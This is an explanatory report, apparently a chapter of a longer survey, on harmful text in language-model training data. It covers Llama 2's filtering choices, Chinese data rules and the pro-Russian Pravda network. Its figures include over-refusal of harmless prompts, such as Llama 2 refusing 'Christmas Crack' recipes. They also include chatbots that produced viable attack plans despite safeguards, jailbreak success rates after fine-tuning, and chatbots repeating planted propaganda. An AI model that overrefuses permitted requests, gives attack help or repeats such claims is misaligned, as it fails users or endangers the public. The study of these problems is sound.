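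GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The experts included a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. They also did not compare the platforms with a search engine. The four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the test. By the time the report came out in November 2026, authorities had linked AI to the planning of mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

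Developers' own tests can look much better than this. OpenAI reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe answers at least 99.5% of the time when it faced a collection of known attacks on its refusals. For a patient attacker that is less protection than it seems. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a good chance of at least one unsafe answer:

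$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since a person can learn from each failure, as GAO's investigators presumably did. But a company can suspend an account long before the two hundredth attempt.

Nobody can suspend the user of an open-weight model, and many of these models also refuse less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, written without any attempt to trick it. Beam refused 64.6% of them and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. Only Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%, and the other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. Reflection's account of the training shows why these figures are hard to raise. In one stage, Beam's safety model became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, and the next stage reversed much of both changes.

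Removing dangerous text before training would give some protection when refusals fail, but it would have prevented only part of what GAO found. The bomb plans included exact dates and times around scheduled public events. A model can hardly have learned those from text that its developer collected months earlier, so the platforms probably found them through web search or the investigators supplied them. But a model could have learned the instructions for building the bomb in pre-training.

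## Llama 2, July 2023: hateful text kept on purpose

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta had left hateful text in the training data, as OpenAI apparently had with GPT-4, but unlike OpenAI it explained why. It argued that a model trained on hate speech can be better at recognising it, and that heavy filtering can erase some groups of people from the data. Experiments support both claims, but the improvement in recognition is small, and how much filtering erases groups depends heavily on the filter.

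### Meta's decision

Meta explained its reasoning in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the release. It excluded some sites that hold a lot of personal information and did no other filtering. Besides its arguments about hate speech detection and erasure, Meta claimed that a model trained on less aggressively filtered text needs fewer examples in post-training to learn safe behaviour. Meta said it had observed this but gave no figures.

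To measure toxic text in the corpus, Meta ran a hate-speech classifier on a random tenth of the English documents. About 0.2% of them scored 0.5 or higher. This probably underestimates how many pages contain some hate, because Meta averaged the scores of each page's lines. A long news article with three racist comments underneath would usually score below 0.5. Elazar and colleagues, who reported 5.75% for C4, counted any document with at least one toxic sentence.

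Meta also tested the base models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Between 21% and 26% of Llama 2's outputs were toxic, depending on the model's size, compared with 22% to 23% for the first Llama. The smallest Falcon model, whose developers had blocked millions of web addresses, produced toxic text only 14.5% of the time. Meta speculated that Llama 2 did no better than its rivals because Meta had filtered its data lightly. But a larger Falcon model scored 23.4%, so filtering can't be the whole explanation.

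Meta warned developers to use the base models only after "significant safety tuning", and did this tuning itself for the chat versions. Annotators wrote hostile prompts about crime, hate, self-harm and unqualified advice, and safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta had annotators choose the safest of several answers instead, and trained the model to produce the kind of answer they chose. It also generated answers after putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, then trained the model to answer that way without the instruction.

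To see how much safety training the model needed, Meta varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000, alongside 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour. More safety data made the answers to hostile prompts much safer without changing average helpfulness, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The model refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

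### Recognising and producing toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of Meta's argument about hate speech detection. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora, one of them C4 without its usual word-list filter. For the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective API to score every document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed everything above a threshold. They also tried C4's word list and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic pages.

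The team measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on sets of labelled hate speech and testing it on further examples. They measured production by giving the models prompts likely to draw out toxic text and scoring the results with Perspective. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
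|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Meta was right that there is a trade-off, but filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced recognition. Removing pages that Perspective scored above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and lowered recognition by less than 2%. Only the strictest filter lowered recognition much, mainly on examples that people had written to fool detectors. On the hardest set of those, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The fall in toxic output may look somewhat larger than it is, because Perspective scores were used both to select pages for removal and to measure the results.

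A company that wants a hate-speech detector can also fine-tune a model on labelled examples, as Longpre and colleagues did with every model in the table. After fine-tuning, even the model pretrained without any pages above 0.5 scored between 82 and 91 on the four tests. Detection is therefore a good reason to train a specialised moderation model on hateful text, but a weaker reason to train a general model on it when other people will build products on that model.

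Filtering also slightly reduced the models' general ability. With the 0.5 threshold, the average score on question-answering tests unrelated to hate fell by 2.0%. The loss may come from having less training text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this explanation with very small models. Deleting the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus, slightly harmed performance, but deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed it as much.

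However, the inverse filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiment raised the question-answering score by 1.7%, even though it also removed text. Some pages that Perspective rates as toxic are evidently useful. Books may be part of the reason, since they had the most profane and sexual content of any source the team examined and were also among the best written.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives more general support for keeping text. It found in experiments that a model can do better on less filtered data if it is large enough and trained for long enough. The paper is about low-quality text rather than hateful text, but it suggests that large models can tolerate a lot of bad data without becoming less capable.

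### Whether toxic data makes a model easier to clean up

Meta's claim about post-training is more surprising than its claim about detection, because it implies that a chat model could be less toxic if its base model had been trained on more hateful text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training one-billion-parameter models on C4 and adding text from the message board 4chan, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the corpus. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the amount of clean text.

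Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. It represents each concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a unit vector in the concept's direction. If the value is close to 1, suppressing the concept will also disturb an unrelated one. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the team added more examples of it. They expected the same for toxicity, which is rare in C4. In the real models, a simple classifier did identify toxic text from the internal activations somewhat more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

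The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen prompts.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
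| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on human or AI preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic with every method. The steering that produced the score of 2.6 is not very practical, since it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little of this damage and still left the 4chan model less toxic on this test than strong steering left the clean one. The 4chan text helped very little with fine-tuning on example answers, which is how Meta began its safety training. It helped a good deal more with preference training, which Meta used for most of its safety training.

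These results make Meta's claim plausible, but they don't show that it was true of Llama 2. The smallest amount of 4chan text Li and colleagues added was 5% of the corpus, and steering worked best at around 10%. Meta's classifier labeled 0.2% of documents toxic. That figure measures something different from the 4chan percentages, but it is unclear whether so little hateful text would help at all.

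The benefit also depends on steering or safety training after pretraining. Anyone who downloads an open-weight base model can use it without either, and would then get the more toxic version. The 4chan text also didn't protect the models against deliberate attacks by itself. Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the model trained without 4chan text and 82% on the model trained with it. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, but the team used only 200 prompts, so that difference could well be chance.

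### Who a filter removes

Meta had good reason to worry about erasure, because C4's word list had removed much more African American English than White-aligned English. Two 2021 papers that Meta cites showed that efforts to reduce toxicity can have a similar effect on a finished model.

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on C4 after removing pages with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. When the models were given harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 44% without the extra filtering to 28%, 20% and 17%. But reducing toxicity also made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, even when it was positive. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after the strongest measures, so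 some of the later improvement was probably a drop in false alarms.

These filters were extremely strict. A score of 0.2 means that Perspective puts the chance of a page being toxic at about 20%. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, yet the mildest filter removed 15% of them and the strictest 78%. Most of the deleted pages were therefore ones that Perspective itself considered probably harmless. (Longpre and colleagues lost far more text at the 0.5 threshold, at least partly because their copy of C4 still had the pages with listed words.)

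Welbl and colleagues also tried leaving the corpus unfiltered and filtering the output. A program generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier rated safe enough. If none passed, it returned the least toxic. This reduced the 44% to 5%, a much better result than deleting most of the training data. The result supports Meta's preference for later safeguards, but only when a company runs the model itself.

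Safeguards added after a model's initial training can also exclude people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to an already trained GPT-2 model. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Strengthening another method raised the model's perplexity on African American English from about three times its perplexity on equivalent White-aligned text to almost 400 times.

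Xu and colleagues blame the labelled examples that all four methods relied on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Abuse also often names the group it targets, so a classifier learns to treat words like "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse. A developer who keeps the corpus intact but uses such labels in post-training can end up with the same problem. Llama 2's chat models seem to have had it to some degree. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) found that they refused 19%, 17% and 35% of non-toxic prompts, that the largest model refused most often, and that refusal rates differed across demographic groups.

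*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) is the most direct comparison of corpus filters. It first surveys 55 technical reports on language models and identifies eight strategies for keeping harmful text out. Some developers used only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or pages that Reddit users had recommended. Others compared pages with high-quality text, ran toxicity classifiers, applied word lists and similar rules, blocked web addresses, or had people help choose the data. The eighth was a general statement that the developer had followed its own safety policy.

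The reports on ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mentioned no strategy. The researchers count GPT-4 among the ten, although its system card describes the filter for erotic text. They conclude that developers lost interest in corpus filtering after a burst of activity around 2021 and turned to post-training. Meta's decision to keep hateful text fits that trend, but Meta was unusual in defending its decision.

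Stranisci and Hardmeier then applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They looked for sentences that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted those people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that a filter removed.

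| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

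Each of the five toxicity filters removed the largest share of sentences from one of the two groups of women. This is partly because of pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose sentences the filters removed. Some of the other deletions were mistakes. One of the most frequent matches on the HateBase list was "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies.

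The two similarity filters removed more sentences about men, but they were poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged.

The filters' effect is smaller than the percentages suggest, and far smaller than the imbalance already present on the web. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering, and on these figures C4's word list would have reduced that to 21.2%. Perspective, which the researchers set to remove only sentences scoring at least 0.8, made almost no difference to any group.

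Llama 2's corpus had the same imbalance. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 50.7% used "he" or related words and 28.5% "she" or related words. *llama we doing this again*, a commentary on the release, points out that Meta noted such skews without saying it had corrected them.

The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't detect the loss of a dialect or of ordinary people's writing, where C4's word list did the most harm. The evidence as a whole supports Meta's worry about word lists and very strict thresholds. It gives much less reason to avoid a good classifier that removes only the most clearly hateful pages.

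### Rewriting and tagging instead of deleting

A developer can also change a harmful page instead of keeping or deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a model of 1.7 billion parameters this way. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model and a smaller classifier each rate every page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the higher rating counts.
2. For pages rated 1 to 3, another language model writes new versions that explain the context and the harm. It uses 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lessons, and the team produced about 100 billion tokens of this text.
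3. Pages rated 4 or 5 become dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
4. A language model turns those dialogues into articles that resemble educational web pages, which the team calls moral education.
5. The team inserts a special warning marker at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a program discards the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the marker.

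The team gave all versions of the model ordinary safety training, after which harmful requests almost never succeeded on any of them. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the team then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics problems to test how well the safety training lasted. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

| Training data | Attack success |
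|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model was never trained on harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. *Deep Ignorance* applies this hypothesis to tendencies but not to technical knowledge. The filter was very broad, and even financial advice could raise a page's rating, so the result is weak evidence of what removing hate speech alone would do.

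The warning markers lowered the rate most, by 11.6 percentage points. Adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered it by 10.2 points, and refusals lowered it by another 8.5. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures that step helped least, lowering the rate by 5.1 points. The team added the steps in a fixed order, so their contributions might differ in another order. The markers also had to be present from pre-training. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

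Rewriting can lose information. In one of the paper's examples, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child that some people "did very hurtful things". The printed opening mentions neither Duluth nor the year. A model trained only on such versions would learn that lynching was wrong but might learn little about who did it, where and when. The paper's model did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as one trained on the raw pages, but those tests would hardly detect a loss of this kind.

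The attack tests covered harmful requests of many kinds, so they also leave it uncertain whether rewriting is the best remedy for hate in particular. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences reduced the models' bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases. Deleting the sentences worked much better. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) got better results with a different rewriting method, which substantially reduced toxic output and made the generated text only slightly worse.

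*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that first saw the rewritten and other safety material at the start of pre-training, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often gave the most lasting safety. Starting at the beginning worked better when the developer also steered the output away from harmful text.

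For an open-weight model like Llama 2, the 8.4% is probably too optimistic. The warning markers work together with a program that checks possible continuations, and someone who downloads the model can generate text without that program. What the model learned from the rewritten pages and refusals would be harder to remove, because it is in the parameters. But Maini and colleagues tested only harmless fine-tuning, so their results don't show how safe the model would remain if someone deliberately fine-tuned it on hateful text.

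## China's rules on training data, 2024: an official limit on harmful text

Meta and OpenAI decided for themselves how much harmful text to leave in their training data, but the Chinese authorities have set a limit. Under it, a developer should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes incitement against the state, terrorism and pornography. The documents that set this limit are not formally law, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow them.

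### Which rules are in force, and how binding they are

The binding rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that doesn't offer its model to that public is exempt. The measures ban content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They also require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data, but they contain no percentages. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators may ask where the training data came from, and in serious cases can suspend the service.

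The 5% limit is in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the committee. The document explains how a company should assess itself before filing. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report.

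In April 2025, two government agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), issued a national standard with the same title. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAMR and SAC, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and is the current text. It names Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted it. Its preface doesn't mention withdrawing the 2024 document, which the law firm MoFo still lists among China's non-mandatory technical standards.

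The 2025 standard is officially only "recommended", but in practice regulators treat it as a requirement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, because companies must submit material such as keyword lists and test questions when they register a service. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the regulator may take down public services that have not completed their filing.

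The 5% limit is in the main text of both documents. The pass rates for the finished corpus were also in the main text in 2024, but the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix "for reference". This may not be a relaxation, because a companion standard that took effect on the same day, SAMR and SAC's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), gives the same rates in its main text and treats a corpus that misses them as non-compliant. Both 2025 standards are only recommended.

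### From a source to a finished corpus

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from it.
2. After collecting, the developer samples again. If the share is above 5%, the developer must not train on anything from that source.
3. The developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods.
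4. The developer checks the result. People examine at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software examines at least 10% of all the data, and there the pass rate is 98%.

Suppose a developer samples 2,000 pages from each of two websites. Reviewers find 60 bad pages, or 3%, on a news site, so it passes. They find 140, or 7%, on a forum, so it fails, and the developer cannot use any of it, including the harmless 93%. The news site goes on to the second check, and the developer must then filter out its bad pages. The 5% is therefore a limit for admitting a source, and the finished corpus has to be cleaner. If that corpus has 10 million documents, software must examine a million of them and human reviewers must examine 4,000. The corpus passes only if the software flags no more than 20,000 documents and the reviewers flag no more than 160. The pass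 rate required in the human review is probably lower because people notice harmful text that keywords and classifiers miss.

The standards don't say how many pages to sample from each source, and this matters. If the developer had sampled only 100 pages of a forum where 7% of the pages are bad, the forum would have had a fair chance of passing:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.07^{k}\,0.93^{100-k}\approx 0.29$$

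The limit's effect also depends on what counts as a source. The 2025 standard defines one as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset "or the like". A forum that exceeds the limit on its own could therefore be used as a small part of a large dataset, although the developer would still have to filter its pages. Mendu and colleagues found that 4.1% of pages in raw Common Crawl are toxic, so by their definition of harm the whole archive would pass as a single source. The Chinese list of harms is much broader, so the archive might fail under it.

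The companion standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. All text in one language counts as one type, so a developer could have at most 100 sources of Chinese text. This rule is hard to apply to web text, because even Google Patents, the largest site in C4, supplied only 0.46% of that corpus. Anyone who trains on the open web would have to count whole datasets as sources, which makes the 5% limit much less precise.

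The companion standard also requires developers to assess whether their data is true, but it sets no pass rate for truth, and an inspector checks only that the developer made the assessment.

Companies run all these tests themselves or choose who does. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, reports that almost no companies hire an outside assessor. It cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could conceal forbidden data. The authorities do test the finished model before they approve it, and provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to control a model's answers than to clean its training data. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for looser control of training data and more restrictions on output. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown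 University, considers it unclear how far companies will follow the standards.

### What the list of risks contains

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks. The first four categories below, with 29 of them, define illegal and unhealthy information.

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information |
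| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical ones | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content |

The first category lists opposition to the political system alongside terrorism and ethnic hatred, as if they were harms of the same kind. Its wording is also vague. An accurate history of a famine could count as harming the national image, and the category's last item covers any "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations".

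The tests put extra emphasis on political content. The standard describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category, 100 for each kind of discrimination, and no minimum for the other categories. In TC260's 2024 version, a model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to make its model answer political questions in a way the authorities will accept, rather than refuse them all.

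Weapons knowledge has no entry of its own, though some of it might count as endangering national security. The 2024 document contained an instruction for companies to watch for AI that could help create biological or chemical weapons, but the national standard leaves it out. TC260 deals with some longer-term dangers in a separate advisory framework. The framework's second version, from September 2025, shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

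A percentage limit would do little to keep out weapons text, because usable instructions are probably so rare that a corpus could pass every test with all of them still in it.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Ball and Hackemann cite several studies and news reports as evidence that DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot systematically refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and that they promote the Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and relations with the United States.

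These answers don't show whether the cause is the corpus, post-training or a filter on the running service. But in one case, Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model had already written the answer, so the most likely cause is a filter on its output.

There is also evidence of deliberate tuning. According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The figure in the published standard is only 500.

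The best evidence for an effect of training data comes from Western models. Studies found that some of them also give censored answers when a user writes in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Their developers had little reason to train them to do this. Ball and Hackemann attribute it to the available Chinese text, which the government heavily influences through censorship and its own publications. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the state's influence on the Chinese web, not companies' removal of text from their training data under the 5% rule.

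A researcher could separate the causes by giving an open-weight base model the opening of an article about Tiananmen, as DFRLab did with Russian propaganda, and comparing its continuation with the finished chatbot's answer. If the base model continued the article accurately and the chatbot refused, post-training would be the likely cause. Ball and Hackemann describe no such comparison. Their evidence suggests that all three causes contribute but doesn't show how much each does.

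### Whether safety filters help censors

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe can also serve other purposes. A classifier removes whatever its owner trained it to recognise, so whoever defines harm decides whether the system protects people or censors them. Classifiers can remove more abstract things than keyword lists can, such as viewpoints, and better language models are making classifiers easier to build. Few organisations can afford to filter a corpus and train a large model on it, but a government can require companies to do so by law, much as the Chinese rules do.

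Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI. China, for example, has kept Western chatbots out. Keyword censorship is older than chat models and doesn't depend on safety research. The argument is stronger for classifiers, because a tool that can distinguish an article about terrorism from one promoting it could, with different training examples, distinguish an article about a protest from one supporting it. Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They want better tests for suppressed information, enough competing models that users have a choice, and access to developers' data and methods for at least independent auditors.

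The best reply is that the same tool can apply very different criteria. A filter for weapons knowledge can test for what a text would enable someone to do. A detailed protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous meets that test whatever its author's politics, and Chinese and American virologists could probably agree on most cases. The criterion of "harming the national image" depends instead on what readers will think of a government. If the developer keeps the technical criterion narrow and publishes it, outsiders can check whether the filter also removes history or journalism.

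A list of what to filter should be narrow as well as public. China's list of risks is public, but it isn't narrow, because it ends with whatever else the law prohibits. Western developers rarely meet the reply's conditions either. OpenAI reported filtering CBRN material for GPT-4o but did not publish the criteria in its system card. There is some excuse, because a very detailed list of dangerous papers would help an attacker, but auditors could see the details in confidence.

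The reply also doesn't cover hate speech or political falsehood, where somebody has to judge opinions. For C4, that judgement came from a stock photo company's word list. Meta and OpenAI made the judgement themselves, and in China the state makes it with help from the companies it regulates. A private company's choice is less dangerous as long as its competitors can choose differently, but the Chinese rules apply to every chatbot offered to the mainland public.

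The European Union's AI Act instead requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act sets no maximum share of harmful text. A good summary could show outsiders that a developer had used a racist forum or a state broadcaster, but the duty to publish would not require the developer to remove either one.

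## The Pravda network, 2025: propaganda that may be written for training data

People wrote most of the false text in web corpora for human readers, and crawlers copied it. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by a US non-profit, argued that one large network of pro-Russian websites is probably aimed at the crawlers. Common Crawl has since archived tens of thousands of the network's pages. So far, though, the evidence that these pages affect chatbots' answers is mostly about live web search, with little about training.

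### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the Pravda network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites write nothing of their own. They copy text from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate much of it automatically, and post it on pages for particular countries, languages or politicians. ("Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the news site Pravda.ru.)

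The American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites. To estimate their output, it picked ten at random, which published an average of 213.4 articles each in 48 hours. It scaled this up to 20,273 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, was not in the sample. The true total is probably higher.

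NewsGuard turned this estimate into "3,600,000 articles in 2024" and wrote that these articles were now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems. The sample came from January and February 2025 and measured only what the network published, not what any model had learned.

Few people read the sites. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, their home pages often fail to scroll, and automatic translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries.

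The American Sunlight Project inferred from the network's huge output and neglect of human readers that the sites are mainly meant for search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect training text. It called this tactic "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model). It also considered two other motives, which could exist alongside this one. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across the claims elsewhere, for example on Wikipedia, where some articles have cited the network. Or they may want a claim to look credible because many seemingly separate sites repeat it.

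It is reasonable to infer that the network's articles may be written for training data, but the same facts also fit a more ordinary explanation. Copying and translating text by machine is cheap, and if the operator's funders counted articles instead of readers, the operator would have little reason to fix the sites' scrolling.

### What is known about intent

The American Sunlight Project cites timing as further evidence, dating the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the American Sunlight Project's own report also gives early 2022 in a footnote. The network could still have started targeting training data later. The sites also use search engine optimisation, which shows that the operators want automated systems to find them, but ordinary publishers have done the same since the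 1990s.

The most direct evidence is a January 2025 speech by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quotes this as a preview of the network's strategy but gives no evidence that Dougan runs the network or speaks for it. He also complained that existing models had a Western bias from their training data, so he evidently didn't think the plan had worked yet. His speech shows that at least one pro-Kremlin propagandist wants to influence training data, but it is still an inference that TigerWeb shares this aim.

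Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so their boasts should be treated with some caution.

### Two tests with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used an "innocent" prompt to ask neutrally whether the claim was true, a "leading" prompt to ask about it as if it were true, and a "malign" prompt to try to get the chatbot to write misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.

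One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles.

Alyukov and colleagues, at universities in Manchester and Bern, ran a smaller test on 22 April 2025 and published it in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of their 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five were about obscure details that they had found only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city.

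| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10, with unnamed scores | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests' results differ much less on links than on false answers. Much of the gap in false answers probably comes from the prompts. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had also produced false answers 5% of the time, its other two kinds would have had to average about 48% to reach the overall figure. That is quite plausible, since ChatGPT wrote 80 of 100 false stories when given leading prompts in NewsGuard's 2023 test. NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate results for each kind of prompt, so outsiders can't check this.

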